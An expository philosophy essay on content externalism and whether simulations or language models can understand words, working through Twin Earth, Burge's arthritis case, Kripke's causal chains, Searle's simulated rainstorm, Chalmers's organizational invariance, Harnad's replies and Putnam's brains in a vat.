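# Does Understanding Depend on Links to the World? Content Externalism, Simulated Minds and Deployed AI Models

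## What it means to say that meaning depends on surroundings

Content externalism is the view that what some thoughts and words are about depends partly on the thinker's physical or social surroundings. A thought's content is what it represents. The belief that rain is wet represents rain as wet, and it is true if rain is wet. Philosophers call the relation between a word or thought and the thing it is about "reference", so the English word "rain" refers to rain. Internalism, the rival view, holds that what is inside the thinker fixes content, or at least the part of content that matters for understanding.

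The dispute bears on whether two systems could be exactly alike inside while only one of them understands the word "rain". Many properties can differ between things that are alike inside. Two men can match in every organ while only one is an uncle, because being an uncle depends on somebody else having a child. Such properties are relational, meaning that a thing has them because of how it relates to something else. Organizational invariants, by contrast, survive any change that keeps the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts. If understanding is even partly relational, a perfect internal copy of someone who understands might lack it. Externalism is the main reason to take that possibility seriously, though its best-known arguments support weaker conclusions than people sometimes draw from them.

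### Twin Earth

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam published the most famous of these arguments in 1975. Putnam imagined a planet that matches Earth in nearly every detail, down to a duplicate of each person and a language its people call English. The one difference is the liquid that fills its lakes and falls as rain. It looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it is not H₂O. It has a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ. He set the story in 1750, when nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart.

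Oscar, a man on Earth, has a duplicate, Twin Oscar. The same words run through their heads, and they would react the same way to anything. Each says "Water is wet." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind*, both men speak truly, but a fact about H₂O makes Oscar's sentence true and a fact about XYZ makes Twin Oscar's true. So the word "water" refers to a different liquid for each man. Since the two men are the same inside, the difference comes from the liquid that each of them, and everyone he talks to, has always drunk and washed in.

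Putnam used the case to challenge two assumptions behind most earlier theories of meaning. The first was that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state, which involves nothing outside the person. The second was that a word's meaning determines which things it applies to. Together they imply that two people in the same psychological state must apply "water" to the same stuff, but the twins don't. Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Putnam gave up the idea that meaning is a state of the speaker but kept a form of the link between meaning and reference.

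Putnam argues that Oscar's word "water" excluded XYZ in 1750, even though Oscar would have called a glass of it "water". When someone points at a glass and says "this is water", they mean that anything counts as water if it is the same liquid as this, and the same as most of what people around here call water. It can take centuries to find out whether two samples are the same liquid, so Oscar would have made a mistake about XYZ that later chemists could correct. The argument assumes that speakers intend to name a natural kind, whose samples share an underlying nature, and that the liquid in Earth's lakes is a single such kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* observes that if the lakes had held a mixture of H₂O and XYZ, "water" would have covered both liquids and the twins' words could have had the same reference.

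Critics have attacked this part of the argument. Eddy Zemach doubted that pointing at a lake in 1750 could have singled out H₂O. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning*, Noam Chomsky noted that people call some liquids "water" although they contain less H₂O than tea does, which suggests that hidden structure does not determine the everyday word's meaning. The argument also relies on intuitions about an imaginary planet, and experimental philosophers who tested such stories found conflicting intuitions. A smaller flaw is that human bodies are mostly water, so a Twin Oscar full of XYZ would not be an exact duplicate. Another version of Putnam's story avoids this problem because the planets differ over which metal people call "aluminium", and human bodies are not made largely of aluminium.

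Most philosophers still accept the lesson. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025) that "we're all externalists now", which is only a slight overstatement. Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts. If Oscar's sentence is about H₂O, so is the belief it expresses. The belief is still in Oscar. Donald Davidson compared this to sunburn, which is on the skin but counts as sunburn only because the sun caused it. An identical red patch with another cause would be a different kind of burn.

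### Dependence on other speakers

The surroundings that matter in Putnam's story are physical, but other people can also help determine what a word refers to. Putnam admitted to being unable to tell an elm from a beech, and knew only that each was a common tree that loses its leaves. Yet when Putnam used the words, "elm" referred to elms and "beech" to beeches. Because Putnam's ideas of the two trees were the same, the difference had to come from other speakers who can tell them apart and on whom everyone else relies. On a planet where the two words were swapped, a duplicate of Putnam with the same idea of both trees would have used "elm" to refer to beeches.

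Putnam called this arrangement the division of linguistic labour. People who can't test whether something is gold still wear gold rings and discuss the price of gold, and their word "gold" refers to gold because other people can test for it. Deference is using a word to mean what one's community or its experts mean by it.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the point to a case in which the thinker is mistaken. A patient has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it in his wrists for years, that it stiffens the joints, and that it is better to have than cancer. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. A doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history and pains and having heard the same words, in a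 community where doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. In that community the word does not mean arthritis, so the man may well be right when he says "I have arthritis in my thigh." Burge concludes that the man's beliefs differ between the two cases, although the only other difference is how the people around him use the word.

Internalists such as Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal reply that someone who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh does not have the concept of arthritis. They think the patient has a private, broader concept in both communities and has attached it to the wrong English word. This reply fits his odd inferences, but it fits less well with his reaction when the doctor corrects him, because he gives up his claim about the thigh instead of protesting that he meant something else. If Burge is right, the dependence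 on surroundings extends well beyond concepts of diseases and liquids, since he built similar cases around sofas and contracts, which few people could define without a mistake.

In *Naming and Necessity* (1972), Saul Kripke described how a proper name can keep its reference when it passes to someone who knows almost nothing about the thing named. His opponents held that a name refers to whoever fits the description the speaker has in mind. Most people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that an unknown man called Schmidt did the work and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. On the description view, people who say "Gödel" would then be talking about Schmidt, and Kripke thought it obvious that they would not be. In a real case, many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for the natural numbers.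 Richard Dedekind found those axioms earlier, but people who say "Peano" are still talking about Peano.

In Kripke's alternative, a name refers to its bearer through a chain of speakers. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, the friends talk to others, and years later somebody in a marketplace hears of Richard Feynman. This listener knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist and could not tell him from any other, but still refers to Feynman because the chain leads back to him. The chain depends mainly on two conditions. Somebody must first attach the name to its bearer, in what Kripke calls a baptism, and each person who picks up the name must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Someone who hears "Napoleon", likes the sound and gives the name to a pet aardvark breaks the chain, even though the word's history still runs back to the emperor.

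Kripke offered this as a better picture, not a finished theory. A causal path may well lead from "Santa Claus" to a historical saint, but children who use the name are probably not talking about him. So a causal link to a thing is not enough for reference. The link must be of the right sort, which requires, among other things, that the speaker intend to go on using the name as others do.

### What the twins share

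Internalists start from what the twins in Putnam's story have in common. Oscar and Twin Oscar both go to the tap when they are thirsty and run indoors when it rains, apparently for the same reasons. We could predict what either man would do next without knowing any chemistry. This suggests a distinction between two kinds of content. Wide content depends on surroundings, so Oscar's belief that water is wet has a wide content that Twin Oscar's belief lacks. Narrow content is whatever content internal duplicates share. The main internalist reply to Putnam is that the twins share some narrow content, and that it explains their reasoning and behaviour.

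Jerry Fodor gave the reply its best-known form in 1987. He argued that people act because of what they believe and want, so the content of those states must help to cause the action. But what a thing can cause depends on what it is like in itself. An astronaut who lifts a hundred kilograms on the Moon is not necessarily stronger than someone who fails to lift it on Earth, since a fair comparison would test both in the same place. Oscar and Twin Oscar would do the same things if they were in the same place. Fodor concluded that the content that explains action must be narrow, because the two men's wide content differs even though the men are alike in themselves.

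Burge rejected the step about causal powers. Biologists sort organs by what they do in their normal setting, and they could reasonably count a heart and a similar organ that pumps waste as different kinds even if a surgeon could successfully swap them. Psychologists may sort beliefs the same way.

Segal argued for a more thorough internalism using concepts that refer to nothing, such as those of witches and phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off and that chemists once used to explain fire. These concepts guided what people inferred and did, even though no witches or phlogiston existed to give them their content. If such concepts can have content without help from their surroundings, Segal saw no reason to think that the concept of water needs that help.

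It is harder to say what narrow content is. A description such as "the clear liquid that falls from the sky" looks like something the twins could share, until one notices that "liquid" and "sky" may have wide content of their own. Fodor and Stephen White instead treated narrow content as a function, a rule that takes a setting and returns a wide content. Write *N* for the narrow content of the belief that both men express with "Water is wet". Then:

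*N*(Earth) = that H₂O is wet  
*N*(Twin Earth) = that XYZ is wet

The twins share *N* but differ in the value it takes. The setting has to include the place where each man acquired the concept, or else a quick trip by spaceship would change what Oscar was thinking about. Ned Block proposed that narrow content is instead the role a concept plays in inference and decision. Duplicates plausibly share both the function and the role, but neither is obviously a content, because a function or a role alone does not represent the world as being a certain way and so cannot be true or false. Fodor himself later stopped believing that psychology needed narrow content. An externalist can therefore grant that the twins share all the inner machinery that moves their bodies, and still deny that this machinery fixes what they think.

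### Three things called understanding

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "understanding", which people use for several different abilities. The philosopher Diego Marconi distinguished two of them in 1997. Inferential competence is skill in connecting words with words, as in drawing consequences, paraphrasing and explaining. Referential competence is skill in connecting words with things, such as calling a horse "horse" or checking a drawer when asked whether there are any spoons in it. Most speakers have both, in amounts that vary from word to word. A zoologist can usually say more about manatees than someone who has spent a lifetime among them, but may still be worse at recognising one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites patients who, after injury, could no longer connect words with things but could still reason with them, and patients with the opposite pattern.

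People also use "understands" to mean a kind of knowledge, as in "she understands that it is raining". Knowledge requires truth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* points out, someone can know that it is raining outside only if it is raining outside. Everyone accepts this much dependence on surroundings, whatever their view of content.

Suppose Oscar and Twin Oscar each sit at home in front of a full glass and say "There is water in this glass." Their inferential competence is the same. Each will conclude that the glass is not empty and that tipping it over would wet the table.

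Oscar and Twin Oscar have the same referential skill, but it connects them with different substances. When asked for water, Oscar hands over H₂O and Twin Oscar hands over XYZ, and each is right by the standards of his own language. If somebody secretly swapped their glasses, both men would still say "There is water in this glass", and both would be wrong.

Their knowledge is about different things. Oscar knows that his glass contains water. Twin Oscar knows that his glass contains the liquid he and his neighbours call "water", but he does not know that it contains water, because it doesn't. The secret exchange would make both men immediately lose their knowledge, while their words would keep their meanings. A sound argument that a system cut off from the weather cannot know whether it is raining may therefore still leave open whether the system understands the word "rain".

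### From different content to missing understanding

Nothing in the story makes Twin Oscar deficient. He speaks his language fluently, he can find what he calls water and he knows a good deal about it. Putnam's own verdict was that the two men understood the word differently. The original question, however, was whether one of two internal duplicates might fail to understand, and an argument for that conclusion has to go further than Putnam did. Spelled out, it would run roughly like this:

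1. What a word is about depends partly on the speaker's surroundings.
2. A certain system lacks the links to rain that human speakers have.
3. So its word "rain" is not about rain.
4. So it does not understand the word "rain".

Twin Earth supports the opening premise and, with the right facts about the system, helps to establish line 3. But it is a counterexample to the step from line 3 to line 4. XYZ falls from the sky on Twin Earth, so Twin Oscar's word "rain" is not about rain either, yet he understands it as well as anyone could.

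The argument needs a further premise. One candidate is that the system's word is about nothing, and that nobody can understand a word that is about nothing. Both parts can be challenged. The word may refer to something in the system's own surroundings that takes the place of rain, as XYZ takes the place of water. Philosophers have said this even of a brain in a vat, whose words might refer to features of the computer that feeds it signals. And chemists who believed in phlogiston seem to have understood the word "phlogiston", even though phlogiston does not exist. Paul Boghossian raised a related problem by imagining a planet called Dry Earth, where duplicates of us are under the illusion that a clear liquid fills their lakes and runs from their taps. He argued that externalists have nothing plausible to say about what these people are thinking when they use the word "water". Externalists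 have offered replies, but if the people of Dry Earth are thinking anything at all, the fact that a word lacks a referent does not show that its users fail to understand it.

Another way to fill the gap is to adopt a stronger theory of content. Strong externalism extends the claim defined above from some thoughts to all of them, so that a thinker with none of the right links would have no thoughts at all. Davidson came close to this in holding that an exact copy of a person, created in an instant and without any past, would not have that person's thoughts and might have none. Strong externalism does not follow from Twin Earth, where both men have a long past and many things around them to think about. A third way would be to make referential competence a condition of understanding, but this is partly a decision about how to use the word "understanding" and would need its own defence.

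Externalism also allows a speaker with very few links of its own to refer to things, because the speaker can rely largely on other people's contact with the world. Putnam could talk about elms without being able to recognise one. But both Putnam and Burge required speakers to have some of the common information about a thing. Somebody who thought a manatee was a household appliance would not refer to manatees by using the word.

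That possibility has become a practical one with large language models, computer programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that a model trained only on text may inherit reference from the people who wrote the text, much as the listener in the marketplace inherits "Feynman". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) contains a reply based on Kripke's own condition that borrowing a word's reference requires an intention to defer to other speakers. In a 2022 survey of researchers who build language software, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

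## The simulated rainstorm and what a simulation can reproduce

The American philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that a computer simulation of understanding would not understand anything, just as a simulated fire would not burn down the neighbourhood and a simulated rainstorm would not "leave us all drenched". On his view, whatever a computer simulates, it takes in symbols, rearranges them by rules that depend only on their shapes, and puts out other symbols. Searle defended that view with his Chinese room thought experiment, and he accused people who expected more from models of minds than from models of weather of confusing simulation with duplication.

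Searle thought that brains were machines, and that a machine built from other materials might also understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain. But he thought understanding was as likely to depend on its particular biochemistry as lactation or photosynthesis, and no one expects to get milk from a program that models a cow. He applied the same reasoning to a program that reproduced every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He thought it would copy the pattern of the firings but leave out whatever it is about nerve cells that produces understanding.

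The rainstorm example shows that a simulation can lack properties of the thing it simulates, but not which ones. In *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument*, David Reichert (2026) distinguishes two readings of the comparison when it is applied to consciousness. The first is that a simulation of consciousness is not consciousness. This is true by definition if "simulation" means a fake, but nobody who thinks computers could be conscious believes that fakes are genuine. The second is that a simulation of a brain is not a brain and therefore is not conscious. This follows only if consciousness is one of the properties the simulation lacks, which is the point in dispute. Both objections also apply when the comparison is used to argue that a simulation can't understand.

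According to Conscious Entities' *Dancing pixies* (2009), rain is a loaded example because rain has to be made of water. People who start from a simulated pocket calculator tend to get the opposite impression, since a simulated calculator gives correct sums.

### Two reasons why nobody gets wet

A coat is wet when a liquid covers it or has soaked into it, which requires both a liquid and contact with the coat. A coat hanging next to a full bucket is dry because it isn't touching the water, and tipping the bucket over it would make it wet. A simulated storm lacks the liquid itself, so the coat would stay dry even if you pressed it against the computer.

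So a simulated rainstorm isn't wet for a material reason, that no water is present, and for a relational reason, that nothing is in contact with a liquid. The difference matters because connecting things can supply a missing relation but not a missing material. Suppose a theatre wires a weather model to its sprinklers, so that the audience gets soaked whenever it rains in the model. The cable carries only signals, so the theatre has to supply the water from the mains.

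Suppose that a computer simulates a brain that has never had any contact with weather, and that the simulation does not understand the word "rain". If it lacks only a relation to rain, a camera and a microphone on the roof might supply one, and so might conversation with people who have been caught in a shower, without any change to the computer itself. If it doesn't understand because its chips lack the causal powers of nerve tissue, the camera won't help. Searle took this second view and thought that cameras and motors would add no understanding.

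Content externalism does not support Searle's view, because the Twin Earth argument does not depend on what the twins' heads are made of. Putnam's argument can show at most that a simulated brain lacks a relation to the world. A technician can supply some relations by installing a camera, but others take time to build up. Oscar has had a lifetime of contact with water, whereas a system that gets its camera today has had contact only with today's rain. The system will acquire a history of its own if it keeps running.

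### Causal topology

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers proposed a general test for what a simulation reproduces. It appears in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), which he had written in 1993. Chalmers begins with what it takes for a physical system to run a computation. In the simplest case, a computation is a list of rules of this form:

(*S*, *I*) → (*S*′, *O*′)

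A computation's rules specify that a system in state *S* that receives input *I* must move to state *S*′ and produce output *O*′. A physical object runs the computation if we can match its states, inputs and outputs to those in the rules, so that being in the state matched to *S* and receiving the input matched to *I* reliably causes the state matched to *S*′ and the output matched to *O*′. For something as complicated as a brain, Chalmers replaces the single state *S* with a long list of states, one for each part, and the rules specify how each part's next state depends on the states of the other parts.

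The reliability requirement answers another of Searle's objections. Searle had claimed that, under a suitable interpretation, his wall was running the word processor WordStar. If he was right, any object could run any program, and running the same program as a brain would mean nothing. Chalmers replies that the wall does not run WordStar, because a program's rules must also hold for states that the object never happens to enter. A system with 1,000 parts, each of which can be in any of ten states, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible overall states, and the rules specify what must follow each one. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of states would satisfy these rules at less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power of 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

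Chalmers calls the pattern of interaction among a system's parts its causal topology. The pattern ignores what the parts are made of and how the links between them work. You can move a system, stretch it, or replace a neuron with a silicon chip that responds to the same inputs in the same way, and the topology stays the same. Engineers who replace a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one also preserve it. An organizational invariant is a property that survives every change of this kind. Write *T*(*x*) for the causal topology of a system *x*. Then a property *P* is an organizational invariant if, for any two systems *x* and *y*:

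if *T*(*x*) = *T*(*y*), then *x* has *P* if and only if *y* has *P*.

A running program is a physical process in which voltages affect one another much as neurons do. A programmer can arrange for it to share the causal topology of the thing it models, and it will then have all of that thing's organizational invariants. Chalmers therefore concludes that a simulation replicates a property if and only if the property is an organizational invariant, and merely simulates the rest.

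The simulation has to match the original in enough detail, which for a brain Chalmers puts at the level of neurons or somewhat higher. The "only if" concerns what the modelling itself guarantees. A computer that models a hot day may well be hot, and one that models rain may get wet from a leaking roof, but not because of what they model.

### The test at work

Chalmers himself discusses digestion, flying and knowledge. Adding is a useful contrast.

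| Property | A change that keeps the causal topology | Does the property survive? | What is missing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digesting food | Replace the parts of the gut with pieces of metal that interact in the same pattern | No | The chemistry that breaks food down and releases energy |
| Flying | Move an aeroplane from the air to the ground | No | Height |
| Adding numbers | Replace a calculator's circuits with different ones that interact in the same pattern | Yes | Nothing |
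| Knowing that it is raining | Move the knower, unchanged inside, to a place where it is dry | No | The rain that made the belief true |

Digesting and flying both fail the test for organizational invariance, but for different reasons. The metal gut is made of the wrong material, so better food would not make it digest. The aeroplane has all the parts it needs and only has to take off again. Knowing that it is raining is like flying, because someone who moves to a dry place loses nothing from inside their head and could know that it was raining as soon as they saw rain again. So showing that a property is not an organizational invariant leaves open whether a simulation would need different materials or just a better connection to the world.

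The table's entry for adding shows only that a simulation can get sums right, and leaves open whether anything understands them. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, reports that Chalmers counts a virtual calculator as a real one because it really performs calculations. Reichert makes the same point with a computer that simulates a pocket calculator's hardware down to the wiring, and credits the example to a colleague, Shamil Chandaria. Searle could accept that the sums come out right. He said that his desk adding machine could calculate, but that a computer that prints "4" has no idea that "4" means four.

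A related puzzle is what the numbers in a computer stand for. Reichert observes that the same equations describe, at least approximately, a weight bobbing on a spring and a swinging pendulum. A computer solving them can simulate either, and nothing in the calculation determines which. Reichert does not think this threatens the idea that computers could be conscious, since on that idea consciousness depends on which computation is running, not on what somebody uses it to model. The puzzle matters more for content, because if one internal pattern fits two things equally well, something outside the pattern has to determine which of them it is about. With the spring and the pendulum, the person using the program decides. A brain's pattern is much richer and would fit far fewer things, but Oscar and Twin Oscar share the same pattern, and it fits both H₂O and XYZ.

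### The exception for knowledge and some beliefs

Chalmers claims that most mental properties are organizational invariants, except those that depend partly on the state of the environment. Knowledge is the clear exception, for the reason in the table. Belief is another "on some construals", by which he means externalist accounts of its content. A simulation of Oscar's brain would reproduce whatever that brain contributes to his belief that water is wet, but not the lakes in his environment.

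Chalmers replies that a computation doesn't need to supply the environment, since Oscar's brain doesn't supply the lakes either. Knowledge and belief, so far as they depend on the environment, come from a brain together with its surroundings, and a computation can take the brain's place. It only has to provide the internal contribution, including narrow content if there is such a thing. Chalmers adds that the exception counts against artificial intelligence no more than it counts against neuroscience, which also studies only what is inside the skull.

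Calling this an exception understates how much it concedes to the wetness comparison. If knowledge were the only exception, it would hardly matter, since internalists accept it too. But if Burge is right, beliefs about arthritis, sofas and contracts also depend on the surroundings, and so do hopes and fears that involve the same concepts. Causal topology alone would then not fix the contents of most everyday thoughts, and on strong externalism it would not guarantee the content of any thought. Chalmers writes that a model computationally equivalent to a mind will itself be a mind. A strong externalist could accept this and still hold that a copy of the brain alone copies only part of a mind.

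None of this helps Searle, though. His rainstorm was supposed to show that a computer running the right program lacks something a brain has, but on the relational reading, a brain cut off from the weather lacks it too. If Oscar's brain and a simulation of it were in matching bodies behind the same window, both would have the same relation to the rain outside, and both would lose sight of it if moved to a cellar. An argument from missing relations can count against isolated systems, whatever they are made of, but it gives no reason to favor brains over computers.

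The concession also affects some of the abilities that people call understanding more than others. Inferential competence, such as concluding that the street will be wet if it has rained, looks like an organizational invariant, because it depends on how internal states lead to one another. (Searle would object that a computer's states have no meaning, so moving between them doesn't count as inference.) Referential competence also depends on things outside the brain. A simulated brain might be ready to point at rain or run indoors from it, but it can't do either without a body and some rain. A perfect simulation of a weather forecaster's brain could therefore reason well about rain as soon as the simulation started, yet not know whether it was raining.

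### Harnad's objection

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks Chalmers is wrong to count cognition among the things a simulation can reproduce. In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, Harnad (2012) accepts that a computer can model and help to explain almost any process, but he denies that the right computation is ever enough to produce a mind. He suggests that cognition may be a dynamical property like flying, heating or digesting, which depends on the right kind of physical forces and processes and not just on a pattern that other systems can share.

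Harnad distinguishes between representing a causal structure formally and having it physically. The equation *x*² + *y*² = *r*² captures the structure of a circle, but the equation isn't round. A simulation of the solar system can represent the planets' gravitational attraction as closely as we like, yet no planets move inside the computer. The computer has the causal structure of electronic hardware, which obeys different equations from the ones that govern planets. An artificial heart pumps blood, while a simulated heart only manipulates symbols that we can interpret as blood being pumped.

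Harnad's aeroplane is a model inside a computer, with no wings and no air to hold it up, whereas Chalmers's is a real aeroplane on the ground that lacks only height. When Harnad says that cognition may be like flying, he is worried about missing physical processes, so a better view of the outside world would not be enough to answer him. He does not insist on the chemistry of neurons, and he allows that a synthetic device might think if it has whatever dynamical properties thinking turns out to need.

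Chalmers answered an earlier version of this objection in his 1993 text. He says that hurricanes obviously depend on wind and air, and digestion on particular physical substances, but that there is no equally obvious ingredient that a mind must have. Harnad thinks this reasoning is mistaken. We can see that nothing moves in a simulated solar system, but only the thinker, if there is one, could observe whether anything is thinking inside a simulated brain. We may therefore see no obvious missing ingredient because we are looking from the outside.

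Chalmers also argues that conscious experience, at least, is an organizational invariant. Suppose that a brain and a silicon system share a causal topology but have different experiences. We could replace the brain's neurons with equivalent chips a few at a time. Somewhere in the series there must be two systems that differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences, perhaps red in one and blue in the other. We could then take the neural circuit in which they differ, install the equivalent silicon circuit beside it, and add a switch between the two. Flipping the switch should turn the red experience into a blue one. But the causal topology would stay the same, so the person would act and talk as before and could not even think "something strange just happened". We could flip the switch back and forth, changing the colour each time, and the person would never notice.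 Chalmers finds this absurd, so he rejects the assumption that the brain and the silicon system have different experiences.

Harnad replies that the setup guarantees the silence. If a system that feels and one that does not must behave identically, both will say "I am feeling", though only the first is telling the truth. Flipping the switch might make as big a difference as that between being awake and feeling nothing at all, and no one outside the system could find out.

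Harnad's reply shows that Chalmers's argument does not rule out a hidden physical requirement, but it gives no evidence that there is one. Anyone who relies on the reply must also accept that a person could lose all experience in the middle of a sentence and finish the sentence without a pause. Chalmers sees that as a good reason to look for a mistake, while Harnad sees it as an ordinary consequence of feelings being private. Neither has an experiment that would settle the matter, because both predict the same behaviour.

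The dispute about the switch concerns feeling, and it bears on understanding only if understanding has to be felt. Harnad thinks it does, because for him it feels like something to think. Someone who uses "understanding" to mean skill with words and things can ignore the switch. But Harnad also argues that a system that could do everything a person can do would need sensors and moving parts, and that sensing and moving are no more computations than digestion is. He says it is an empirical question whether a purely computational core could do everything else, though he doubts that anyone could divide a brain so neatly. If such a division is possible, the simulation would need a body for these skills, and engineers could connect it to one.

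### Rain that falls inside the simulation

A common reply to Searle is that simulated rain does make simulated things wet. Hofstadter (1981), in *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, gives an early version of this reply to Sandy, a philosophy student arguing with two friends. Sandy says that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a hurricane could include people on the ground, who would experience the wind and rain just as we do. Chris, a physics student, objects that a simulated hurricane isn't wet, no matter how it seems to simulated people. Sandy answers that Chris is looking at the wrong level, because the devastation consists of broken links and violently changed values in the structures stored in the computer's memory, not broken wires.

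Chris complains that on this standard anything could count as a hurricane if you looked at it the right way. Sandy eventually admits that it is "pretty silly" to call a simulated hurricane a hurricane, but argues that thinking seems more like an abstract pattern than a hurricane does, because billions of physically different brains can all think. This is close to Chalmers's position that a simulation can replicate minds even if it cannot replicate weather.

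The reply gets something right about relations. Programmers who simulate a coat along with the storm can reproduce the pattern of cause and effect between the two, so that the simulated coat gets heavier when the simulated rain reaches it and dries by the simulated fire, but they can't reproduce the water. The coat is wet if "wet" refers to that pattern, but in ordinary English the word refers to contact with an actual liquid. Philosophers disagree about whether things in a simulation are real in some other sense. Beisbart (2019), in *Virtual Realism*, argues that if virtual cats are real digital objects, as Chalmers holds, then so are the simulated galaxies that scientists study. *The Virtual Isn't Real* (2024) treats a holographic tiger as a kind of hologram and not a kind of tiger.

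Sandy's argument also needs the simulated people to have experiences, which Searle denies. In *Appearance and Reality* (2022), a post on his Skywritings blog, Harnad makes a similar point about a simulated coconut. Real people who wear goggles and gloves can seem to see and handle the coconut. A programmer could also simulate the goggles, the gloves and the person wearing them, but Harnad says this would just be more simulation, with symbols that outside users can interpret and no one to whom anything could seem wet. Reichert likewise thinks that whether the people in a simulation could rightly call their rain wet depends mostly on whether the right computation is enough for a mind, so the reply can't show that it is.

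Even if Sandy is right about their minds, the simulated people have never stood in our rain. Twin Oscar's word "water" refers to something other than our water, and their word "rain" may likewise refer to whatever process in the computer makes their simulated coats wet.

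## A brain in a vat that has never met a tree

The people in a simulated storm are computer processes, and Searle would deny that they mean anything. Another thought experiment avoids that dispute because its subjects are real human brains. In *Brains in a vat*, the opening chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam argued that brains that had always been in a vat could not think about trees, even if they had exactly the experiences we have when we look at a tree.

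### Why a likeness is not enough

The chapter begins with an ant crawling across a patch of sand and leaving a line that happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Most people would say, after a little thought, that the ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him or a picture of him and did not mean to depict anything. So resembling something is not enough to represent it. Resemblance isn't necessary either, since the printed words "Winston Churchill" represent him without looking like him.

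A person who draws Churchill has him in mind, and the ant did not. This may explain why only the person's drawing represents him, but it doesn't explain how the person's thought is about him. People often assume that a thought, unlike a mark in the sand, is about its object by nature. Putnam called this a magical theory of reference and compared it to the old belief that knowing a thing's true name gives you power over it.

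To show that mental images are no different from marks, Putnam imagined a planet without trees, whose inhabitants have never seen or heard of one. One of them finds a sheet of paper on which spilled paint has made a shape exactly like a picture of a tree, and forms a mental image just like one you might have of a tree. Putnam says this image does not represent a tree, and he thinks the same is true of words in the head. Someone who knew no Japanese could silently recite a memorised Japanese speech about trees, and be hypnotised into feeling that they understood it, and still not be thinking about trees.

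### Brains with no one outside

In the familiar version of the vat story, an evil scientist removes someone's brain, keeps it alive in a tank of nutrients and wires its nerve endings to a computer that supplies the experiences of an ordinary life. Putnam changed the story so that all sentient beings are, and always have been, brains in a vat, tended by automatic machinery that came into existence by chance. The computer gives the brains a shared hallucination, so when one tries to speak, the others seem to hear its words.

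Most of these changes remove a way that the brains' word "tree" might refer to real trees. Brains put in the vat only last week would still refer to trees because of their earlier lives. If there were people outside, the brains could borrow words from them, as the listener in Kripke's marketplace borrows "Feynman". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* points out that they could even borrow words from the evil scientist. A designer who modelled the illusory trees on real ones would also link the word to real trees, though less directly.

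The shared hallucination has a different purpose. *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat* (Wright 1992) notes that the hallucination keeps the brains in communication, so they are not mistaken about one another's existence. They can therefore defer to one another about elms and beeches, but no one in the chain of deference has come across either tree.

Putnam thought it would be absurd to deny that the brains are conscious and intelligent, since they are working human brains that operate by the same rules as ours. Searle's complaint that computer chips are made of the wrong material therefore does not apply to them. If they fail to think about trees, there must be another reason.

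### The argument about "tree"

Putnam's reasoning has two premises, which he then applies to the vat:

1. No representation refers to anything by its own nature, whether it is a picture, a word or a mental image.
2. Nobody can refer to trees without causal contact with trees, or with things in terms of which trees can be described.
3. The brains in the vat have never had causal contact of either kind.
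4. So the brains' word "tree" does not refer to trees.

The argument depends mainly on the causal premise. The claim that nothing refers by its own nature supports that premise by ruling out the main alternative, that the brains think about trees simply because their mental images match ours. Putnam adds that even if real trees existed outside the vat, the brains would use the word "tree" just as they would if there were none.

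Wright stresses that the causal premise is only a necessary condition for reference. It leaves open which causal links are sufficient, so people with quite different theories of reference can accept it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even some internalists, including Searle, appear to accept a condition of this kind. The premise also allows people to refer to things they have never encountered. Someone who has never been near a baobab can think about baobabs as trees with enormously thick trunks. The brains can't use a similar description to think about trees, because they have never encountered wood, leaves or soil either.

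But a word refers to a thing only if the contact with it is of the right kind. Everything a vat brain says depends on a vat, since the brain would die without one. Putnam argues that this doesn't make its word "vat" refer to vats, because the word has no special connection to them. The brain's words for trees and teapots depend on the vat just as much.

### What the word might refer to instead

Putnam mentions three things that "tree" might refer to in the brains' language:

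- trees in the image, meaning the trees that appear in the shared hallucination
- the electronic impulses that cause the brains' experiences of trees
- the features of the computer program that produce those impulses

He does not choose between them. On any of these readings, a brain that thinks "There is a tree in front of me" may well be right. If "tree" refers to a feature of the program, for example, the thought is true when that feature is active in whatever way corresponds to "in front of me". Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, extends the point to most of what the brains believe about their surroundings. If a word refers to whatever regularly causes the brain to apply it, the brain will usually apply it correctly. Chalmers later argued for a similar conclusion in a different way.

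Ludwig also points out that when the brains talk about "people", they are responding to one another, and they are all brains. Their word "world" is causally connected with the vat. So their sentence "We are people in the world" might be a true statement that they are brains in a vat. If that translation is wrong, Ludwig says, it is because "people" and "world" play a different role in their language than "brain" and "vat" do in ours. In that case, causal contact alone does not determine what a word means.

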